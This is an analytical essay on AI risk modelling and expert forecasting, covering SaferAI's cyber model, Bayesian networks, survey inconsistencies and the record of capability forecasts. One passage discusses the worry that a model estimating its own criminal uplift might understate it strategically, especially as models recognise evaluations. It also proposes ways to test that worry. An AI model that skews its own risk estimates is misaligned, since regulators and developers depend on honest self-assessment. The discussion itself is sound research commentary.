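A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, combines the values into a figure for annual damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert preserves the tendency of some experts to give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert gives 80% for each of two steps and another gives 20% for each. Drawing by expert produces an average chance of success at both steps of (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 34%. Averaging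 the experts' answers for each step before multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Estimating the present risk also requires placing a real AI system on the benchmark scale. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues' cyber report used a system that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The system had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

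With the AI systems of October 2025, modelled expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. AI appeared to reduce damage in the other two, partly because the estimators thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the PERT example, changing the limits from 100 and 900 to 150 and 250 lowers the average from 300 to 200, even though the best guess stays at 200. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because a change in the shape of a range can make AI look protective.

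Little of this is Bayesian updating. When a new benchmark result arrives, the network looks up the experts' estimates for that result and doesn't revise them with a likelihood ratio. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network also can't calculate the chance of success at one step given success at another.

The beta distributions would allow real updating if there were data, but attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often don't publish anything. If six of ten observed attempts succeeded at the step in the earlier example, the parameters would change from 4 and 8 to 10 and 12, and the average would rise from 33% to 45%.

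### What the nine experts found hard

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. People who agree to spend weeks on a study of AI risk may take that risk more seriously than people who decline, so the panel might not be typical of the profession.

The panel followed the IDEA protocol for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, in which criminals demand payment after locking or stealing its data. The scenario had ten factors with five tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate required four numbers and a written reason, for a total of 400 numbers over two rounds. Superforecasters led the discussion between the rounds. To limit the work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

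The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people might if they considered their colleagues equally well informed. The correlation was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. The correlation doesn't measure calibration, because an expert who ignored the group may be right and the group wrong.

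Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it. Another gave the same number for all five tasks, which would mean that greater AI ability made no difference.

The experts found it particularly hard to use a technical test to estimate steps that aren't mainly technical. Many felt they couldn't infer from a benchmark score whether a victim would pay, because that depends on company policy and negotiation. They also disagreed about how many new criminals AI would attract. Some thought money and reputation were bigger barriers to entry than technical skill. If they are right, a benchmark score is weak evidence about the number of attackers, and estimates of that number should have a wide range.

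The questions were also difficult because attackers may use the same kind of step several times, and the experts had to give one probability covering every use. They had to imagine how many times the step would be used and how success on one occasion would affect the next.

### Berkeley's Bayesian network

In January 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published Jackson and colleagues' proposal for Bayesian networks. Their approach represents a wide system of causes, including what defenders do, whereas SaferAI follows an attack step by step. It is meant to estimate how likely it is that AI has pushed a threat past a risk threshold.

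The paper's example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make people reveal passwords or open harmful files. Jackson and colleagues consider how AI affects the realism of the messages, how closely attackers can tailor them to each victim, how much of the work they can automate and how many messages they send. They also consider how AI helps defenders.

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node with a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In this invented example, the chance that a phishing campaign fools anyone at a company depends on whether the attackers use AI to tailor their messages (40% likely) and whether the company's mail filter works well (50% likely). The table shows the campaign's chance of success in each case.

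| | Filter works well | Filter works badly |
|---|---|---|
| AI-tailored messages | 20% | 60% |
| Ordinary messages | 5% | 30% |

Before anyone observes anything, the campaign has a 26.5% chance of success. Updating a node means fixing it at its observed value and recalculating the others with Bayes' rule. If the campaign succeeds, the probability that the attackers used AI rises from 40% to 60%, and the probability that the filter works well falls from 50% to 21%. If an engineer then finds that the filter was working well, the probability that the attackers used AI rises to 73%, because a bad filter can no longer explain their success.

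SaferAI's network can't be used to infer causes from results, as a full Bayesian network can, but a full network needs many more estimates. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2^k probabilities, which is four for two causes and 1,024 for ten. A full network also needs an extension to represent loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Jackson and colleagues present their work as a way to turn broad concerns into variables that people can measure and monitor, and they don't claim to have found a definitive threshold. The phishing case is best read as an illustration of a design, not as an estimate of phishing risk comparable to SaferAI's figures.

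### What the workshop left open

Members of both teams later examined the two approaches together in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors are criticising their own earlier work, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to risk modelling.

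One of its criticisms is that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others too. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose the attackers' AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each step succeeds 80% of the time with a strong system and 20% with a weak one. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵)/2, or about 16%.

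SaferAI avoids part of this error because its experts estimate each step for a stated benchmark result, assuming the previous step succeeded. Its model still leaves out some connections between inputs. For example, more criminals will probably attempt a type of attack if it succeeds more often, but the model treats the number of criminals and the success rate separately. Including every connection would be impractical, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Each extra connection also needs an estimate, which may be too uncertain to help.

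The participants thought that useful estimates require people who understand both the subject and AI, and that few such people exist. SaferAI had difficulty recruiting nine of them, which supports this view. The shortage may be worse in biology, which Murray and colleagues consider further removed from AI than cybersecurity is. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread among specialists over time, but a developer that needs an estimate this year can't wait for that.

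The hardest problem is that there are no outcomes to check the models against. Modellers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes these AI risk models describe haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes. Modellers can measure how much the final figure changes when they vary an input, and check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. These tests can reveal a fragile model, but a model could pass both and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

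Parts of a model may be easier to test. Murray and colleagues propose registering their predictions before somebody runs a controlled experiment on AI uplift. They also say one of their models predicts a substantial rise in one type of ransomware attack per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. Security firms should be able to see such a rise, but it would be difficult to show that AI had caused it, because AI systems improve continually and attack rates change at the same time.

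The workshop participants also pointed out that a model covering only selected scenarios may give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can be enough for choosing a safeguard, but it is much less useful to a developer trying to show that its system is below a risk threshold, because the omitted scenarios could put the total above the threshold.

### Language models as simulated experts

Human estimates were so expensive that SaferAI collected them for only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team wrote profiles of five imaginary security specialists with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one, giving a best guess, a range and reasons. One human specialist then reviewed all the results for implausible values. SaferAI used a single round of estimates because adding another round in early experiments hadn't noticeably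 improved them.

The team also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, so that it could compare the results with those of the human panel.

| | Human panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | | Up to 70% lower than the human estimates |
| Disagreement within the panel | Larger | Smaller |
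| Uncertainty as AI ability increases | Grows | No clear pattern |
| Total risk as tasks get harder | Always rises | Sometimes falls |

The human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Moderate differences in individual factors can produce a gap this large because the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, their product would be 0.45³, or about 9%, of the human figure. The human panel also gave more weight to extreme outcomes, which raised its average above the middle half of its results.

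The occasional falls in estimated risk are hard to defend. By assumption, an AI system that can solve a harder task can also solve all the easier ones, so it shouldn't be less useful to an attacker. The human experts may have had an unfair advantage here, though, because they saw all the tasks at once. Murray and colleagues note that this may have encouraged the experts to give steadily rising answers.

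SaferAI ran other checks before relying on the simulated panel. The panel's estimates tracked the difficulty of Cybench tasks and changed sensibly when the team made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. They also closely matched the estimates of one of two groups of human experts. But the two groups had differed from each other, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth, so the match is weaker support than it seems.

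In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues mention recent studies in which simulated experts' risk estimates correlated highly with human estimates or with known answers. They call these studies promising but say nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms. A high correlation can't show this, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were a tenth of the true value. Simulated experts with that bias could still rank risks correctly, but a regulator couldn't use their estimates to enforce a risk threshold.

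Language models can also generate priors directly. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method in which a language model produces prior distributions for a statistical model and human experts can improve them by adding knowledge in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on structured prediction tasks such as clinical classification, which are much better defined than a question about how AI helps criminals. Another study cited in the workshop paper found that model-generated priors could be informative, but that they varied between language models and were biased towards situations well represented in the training data. Such a method is therefore especially poorly suited to estimating a dangerous capability that nobody has yet seen.

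A more general objection is that the simulated experts share their errors. All five profiles depend on the same training, so if the model has misunderstood how ransomware groups work, every profile will probably repeat the mistake. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the effective number of experts makes five profiles equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts, and increasing the number to 50 still gives about 1.1. A high correlation would explain the low disagreement within the simulated panel, though the low disagreement could also reflect real agreement.

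The same errors may enter the risk model in more than one place. SaferAI also used a language model to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, with a human specialist checking a subset. Errors in judging which tasks are hard could distort both the difficulty scale and the estimates that depend on it. Adding language models from other developers would help if they made different mistakes, but they may not, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

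Using AI systems to estimate their own risk is also worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the simulated estimates, and SaferAI used the same model's Cybench score to represent the state of the art, so the model was in part estimating how much it would itself help criminals. Jackson and colleagues call this circular and warn that as systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers may become more biased, possibly for strategic reasons.

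The simulated panel gave lower estimates than people did, which would be expected if the model were playing down its own danger, but the comparison can't distinguish this from more ordinary explanations. The prompt that Murray and colleagues published with their method describes the estimator as historically overconfident and includes a reminder that AI errors make an attack more likely to fail. Either instruction could lower the estimates. The model also gave a reasonable justification for its estimates, that success on puzzles like Cybench's may not carry over to real attacks.

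Researchers could test this objection by removing the warnings from the prompt and seeing whether the gap with human experts closes. They could also ask older models and models from other developers the same questions. The objection would be much stronger if only the most capable models gave low estimates, and mainly for systems like themselves.

Cooke's seed questions could also help, because getting a language model to answer hundreds of them takes little effort. The analyst would have to choose questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained, so that the model couldn't recall them. A good score would be evidence against ordinary miscalibration, but much weaker evidence against strategic bias, since a model could answer harmless questions accurately and still understate the risk from systems like itself.

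## Do experts give coherent answers to well-defined questions?

Forecasters can check some of the requirements on expert estimates without waiting for any outcome, by asking about the same event in two ways and seeing whether the answers agree. The largest surveys of AI researchers do this deliberately, and the answers often differ by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third round, which 2,778 people answered in October 2023. Respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at everything, but each saw one of two versions of the question. One version, with 1,714 answers, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines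 can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, with 774 answers, defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, and the second group's reached it in 2116.

This is the wrong way round. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. For any date, the probability for occupations should therefore be at least as high as the probability for tasks. The same reversal appears in all four rounds:

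| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the last set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the survey team still finds the size of the gap unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Portfolio also reports the team's warning that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

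Some of the gap could come from a real difference in meaning. "Task" may suggest something short and self-contained, like translating a page, while "occupation" suggests years of judgement and dealing with other people. A researcher could sensibly expect AI to master every self-contained task decades before it masters every job. But the question covered all tasks, including those that aren't self-contained, so she would have answered an easier question than the one she was given.

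Another difference is that only the tasks version told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That can't explain much of the gap by itself. The tasks group gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so a straight line between them gives about 30% by 2037. The occupations group gave 10% by 2037. For the assumption alone to explain the difference, researchers would have to think there is a two-in-three chance that some disruption prevents automation by 2037.

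A more promising explanation is that the earlier questions brought the hardest jobs to automate to mind, without changing what the final question meant. The occupations group had just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had then named a job likely to be among the last. AI Impacts could test this by giving both groups the same introduction and dropping the list of jobs.

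Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the tasks version and far from the 93 years from the occupations version, so the occupations answer seems to be the outlier.

Nobody in this survey contradicted themselves, because each person answered only one version, but the results are still evidence about individuals. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same beliefs. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If every researcher would give occupations at least as high a probability as tasks, the averages would follow the same order, apart from sampling error. They came out in the opposite order, so a good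 number of researchers either read one of the questions differently from how it was written or would give incoherent answers if asked both.

The reversal deserves more trust than the exact dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Suppose a respondent gives 7% within 10 years, 14% within 20 and 30% within 50. Two different curves fit these answers about equally well, to within about a percentage point, and the answers don't settle which is right. One curve assumes the event will eventually happen and reaches 50% after 97 years. The other gives a 40% chance that it never happens and reaches 50% after 129 years.

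### Asking for a year or a probability

The 2023 survey also compared two ways of forecasting the same event. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Each respondent used the same format throughout.

For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. A coherent person's answers in either format would be points on the same curve relating dates to probabilities. Someone who gives 50% at 17 years has to give at least 50% at 20 years, but the second group as a whole didn't reach 50% until year 34. The published date of 2047 combines the forecasts from the two formats, which differ by a factor of two.

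Part of the difference may come from the curve-fitting, since people in the first group named their own 50% date, while the analysts had to infer it for many in the second. The numbers in the question probably also matter, because a respondent who sees "50 years" may take it as a hint about the likely timescale. The fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

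Question format can have a very large effect on estimates of very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have affected the answers as much as the format did, and people are bad at writing tiny percentages. Even so, an analyst who wanted a prior for a rare catastrophe would have no obvious way to choose between the two medians.

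Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while 51% gave at least that chance when the question covered only cases in which people fail to control AI. The narrower event can't be more probable, though with samples of 1,321 and 661, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

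### What share of the panel will say so?

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can study how they revise their forecasts.

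The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute sought prominent people in their fields, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading developers. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom were keen participants in earlier studies. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the American population.

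Most LEAP questions are about measurable quantities, such as a benchmark score or a share of electricity use. But for one of the first, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. When the institute announced its results in November 2025, it reported the 23% as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress.

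Critics objected that the experts had predicted a vote share, which isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Likewise, an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the most popular choice.

The relation between the two numbers can be written out. Let p be the probability that rapid progress really is the best match in 2030. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it isn't. Then:

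expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If everyone recognises rapid progress when it happens and nobody sees it when it doesn't, then a is 100%, b is zero, and the share equals the probability. Other values of a and b give very different results.

| Choose "rapid" if it is the best match | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Probability implied by a 23% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
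| 60% | 2% | 36% |

The formula also assumes that experts reported an average, but the question didn't specify that they should. Someone who gives a 51% chance to unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance to almost none could answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share.

One of the report's authors defended the design, arguing that no objective measurement will show in 2030 which scenario fits best, and that a vote at least creates an outcome the institute can reward people for predicting well. The author agreed that the results needed the words "best matching" but at first thought it fair to present them as probabilities. By early December the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

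The correction seems right, and it came quickly. But rewording the result can't recover the missing probability, because the experts never supplied a or b. The episode is also little evidence that the experts were incoherent. They may all have answered the question well, and the mistake was treating their answers as answers to another question. The accuracy of LEAP's ordinary forecasts is a separate matter, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert substantially underestimated recent progress.

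### Do Metaculus's dates fit together?

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions about when a "weakly general" AI system and a more capable "general" one will arrive. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares past forecasts, when the median date was April 2026 for the weaker system and January 2031 for the stronger, 57 months later. A third question asked directly how many months would separate the weaker system from the stronger, and its median was about 26.

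The figures look contradictory, but one perfectly coherent person could produce something very similar. Suppose she thinks these three futures are equally likely:

| | Years until weak system | Further years until strong system | Years until strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Future 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Future 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Her medians for the two systems are 60 months apart, while her median for the gap is 24 months. The median gap need not equal the difference between the medians, although the mean gap (48 months here) always equals the difference between the means.

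A fair test of coherence needs more than the median of each distribution. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance that the weak system arrives within two years and an 80% chance that the gap between the two systems is under three years. Each condition has at most a 20% chance of failing, so coherent forecasters must give at least a 60% chance that the strong system arrives within five years. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0% for two medians, so the medians alone could not have revealed a contradiction.

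The definitions are also a problem, because a system could in principle meet the harder one without meeting the easier one. The weaker system has to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The stronger one has to assemble a model Ferrari and pass a two-hour Turing test, but its criteria don't mention the game. The third question's title also referred to "superintelligent" AI, and it was unclear which definition of weak AI the question used.

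Different people may also have answered different questions, and some forecasts may have been out of date. But a group can look incoherent even when the same people answer everything at once. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chance of one step in an attack, the chance of a second step given the first, and the chance of both. The first forecaster answers 80%, 20% and 16%, the second answers 20%, 80% and 16%, and the third answers 80%, 80% and 64%. Each forecaster is coherent, because the third answer is the product of the first two. The group's medians are 80%, 80% and 16%, although the first two medians multiply to 64%.

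A group's average can also be coherent when its members are not. If one expert's probabilities for all possible outcomes add up to 110% and another's add up to 90%, their average adds up to 100%. To find out whether individuals are coherent, researchers have to ask the same person related questions and keep her answers separate from other people's. The AI Impacts comparison is stronger evidence than the Metaculus one because it used random groups and an average that preserves the order of the probabilities.

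### What counts as "meaningful uplift"?

LEAP's scenarios run to several paragraphs each, yet people still disagreed about what they described. The critics thought the slow scenario assumed a great deal, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, while some people thought AI had already reached that scenario, according to one of the report's authors. Capability thresholds often depend on a single word. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that it may soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Given only that phrase, one forecaster could count METR's estimated doubling as dramatic, while another could wait for a tenfold increase.

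The same problem affects a threshold of "meaningful uplift" for novices attempting a dangerous laboratory task. Suppose two experts agree completely about how much a model might multiply a novice's chance of success:

| Increase in success rate | Both experts' probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 times | 25% |
| 1.2 to 2 times | 35% |
| 2 to 5 times | 25% |
| More than 5 times | 15% |

The first expert thinks any increase of at least 1.2 times is meaningful, so she says 75%. The second counts only an increase of more than five times, so he says 15%. A survey would record this as a large disagreement about AI, even though the two experts disagree only about what "meaningful" means.

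New evidence makes this worse. If a trial shows convincingly that the true figure is three times, the first expert should raise their estimate to 100% and the second should lower theirs to zero. Their average barely moves, from 45% to 50%, even though the trial has settled the factual question. The result also has no single likelihood ratio, because it supports the claim as the first expert understands it and refutes it as the second does.

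A resolvable version would replace the adjective with a measurement, such as whether novices with the model complete a specified harmless laboratory exercise at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine. It would need to define "novice" and specify the time allowed, whether the model's safeguards are on, how many people take part and who marks the results. It would also need to fix the comparison group's tools, because a search engine in 2027 may provide plenty of AI help. Finally, it would need a deadline and a rule that cancels the question if nobody runs the trial, so the answer would be a forecast conditional on the trial taking place.

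Experts then have to allow for chance variation in the trial's result. If the model truly doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about an even chance of showing at least a doubling. The exercise is also a substitute for something more dangerous, so the developer still needs likelihoods that connect the trial's result to the real threshold.

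## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Researchers can check whether an expert's forecasts are coherent as soon as she gives them, but they need outcomes to check her calibration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration", which is true of AGI, their subject. But some forecasts of benchmark scores have resolved, and most of the scores were higher than the experts expected.

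### The virology test

The most striking forecasting error comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated how that chance would change in 13 scenarios in which AI systems had gained some capability.

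One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1% on average, even on questions in their own specialities. The scenario set a higher bar by requiring an AI system to match the best of five teams of virologists.

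The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, checked existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's paper, adds that models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

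Getting the date wrong also affected the risk estimate. Suppose one coherent expert held both median figures. If p is her probability that AI would match the team by early 2026, when the scenario assumed the test would take place, and r is her estimate of the risk if it didn't, then:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. Her baseline was low because she thought AI would probably fail the test. Once she learns that it has passed, her own figures imply that the risk is 1.5% and that her original estimate was too low by a factor of five, unless she has also learned something that lowers the risk.

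Neither risk figure has been tested, and the outcome in 2028 is unlikely to test them. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower figure and 98.5% under the higher one, so it would take 57 such years to halve the odds of the higher figure relative to the lower one.

Another pair of answers suggests that the conditional estimates are rough. The median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. This is slightly below the 1.5% given if AI matched virologists on a test, although the ability to make a virus seems much closer to an actual epidemic. The conditions differ and the medians are uncertain, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. Safeguards made a larger difference, with protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic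 genetic material lowering the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%.

### LEAP's first results

Forecasts from LEAP, the institute's expert panel, have also been too low. In late 2025 its members forecast the highest score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that, because the question asks for the highest score, the answer will be at least 33% even if later problems are harder.

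The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five about 5% of the time. If five equally good models took the test and their scores were independent, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of them solved five or more. Forecasters predicting a record should allow for lucky scores. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four leading models had already solved three problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. The forecast was too low, but AI's programming ability may have grown less than the scores indicate.

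The time-horizon forecast also looks too low. When LEAP asked in April 2026 for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland had just shortened their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median, and the record had more than seven months to grow by the further tenth needed to reach the experts' median.

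*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in LEAP's first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its even harder fourth tier saturated.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked ahead of the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

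Matching superforecasters' accuracy falls short of beating them, and the comparison is indirect because the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many people who predicted an early AI win also thought it would mean little. One reason they gave was that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection about luck is sound.

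### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts for four months in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

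| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all 38 questions, individual participants also did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

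Forecasts of what drives AI progress were low too. Hadshar, working with the institute, compared the tournament's forecasts with the inputs to an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, when Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They disagreed more about growth, with superforecasters' answers implying that spending would rise by 6% to 11% a year, compared with 34% to 91% in Epoch's inputs, based on past trends. Replacing Epoch's inputs with the superforecasters' moved the model's median date from 2036 to 2065.

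### A group that came closer

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts that 421 people made around the start of that year. These forecasters were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

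| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

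The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, the set of puzzles SaferAI uses in its risk model. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that they didn't extend the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high hacking scores.

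The survey also asked about something close to a capability threshold, the risk levels in OpenAI's framework. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category.

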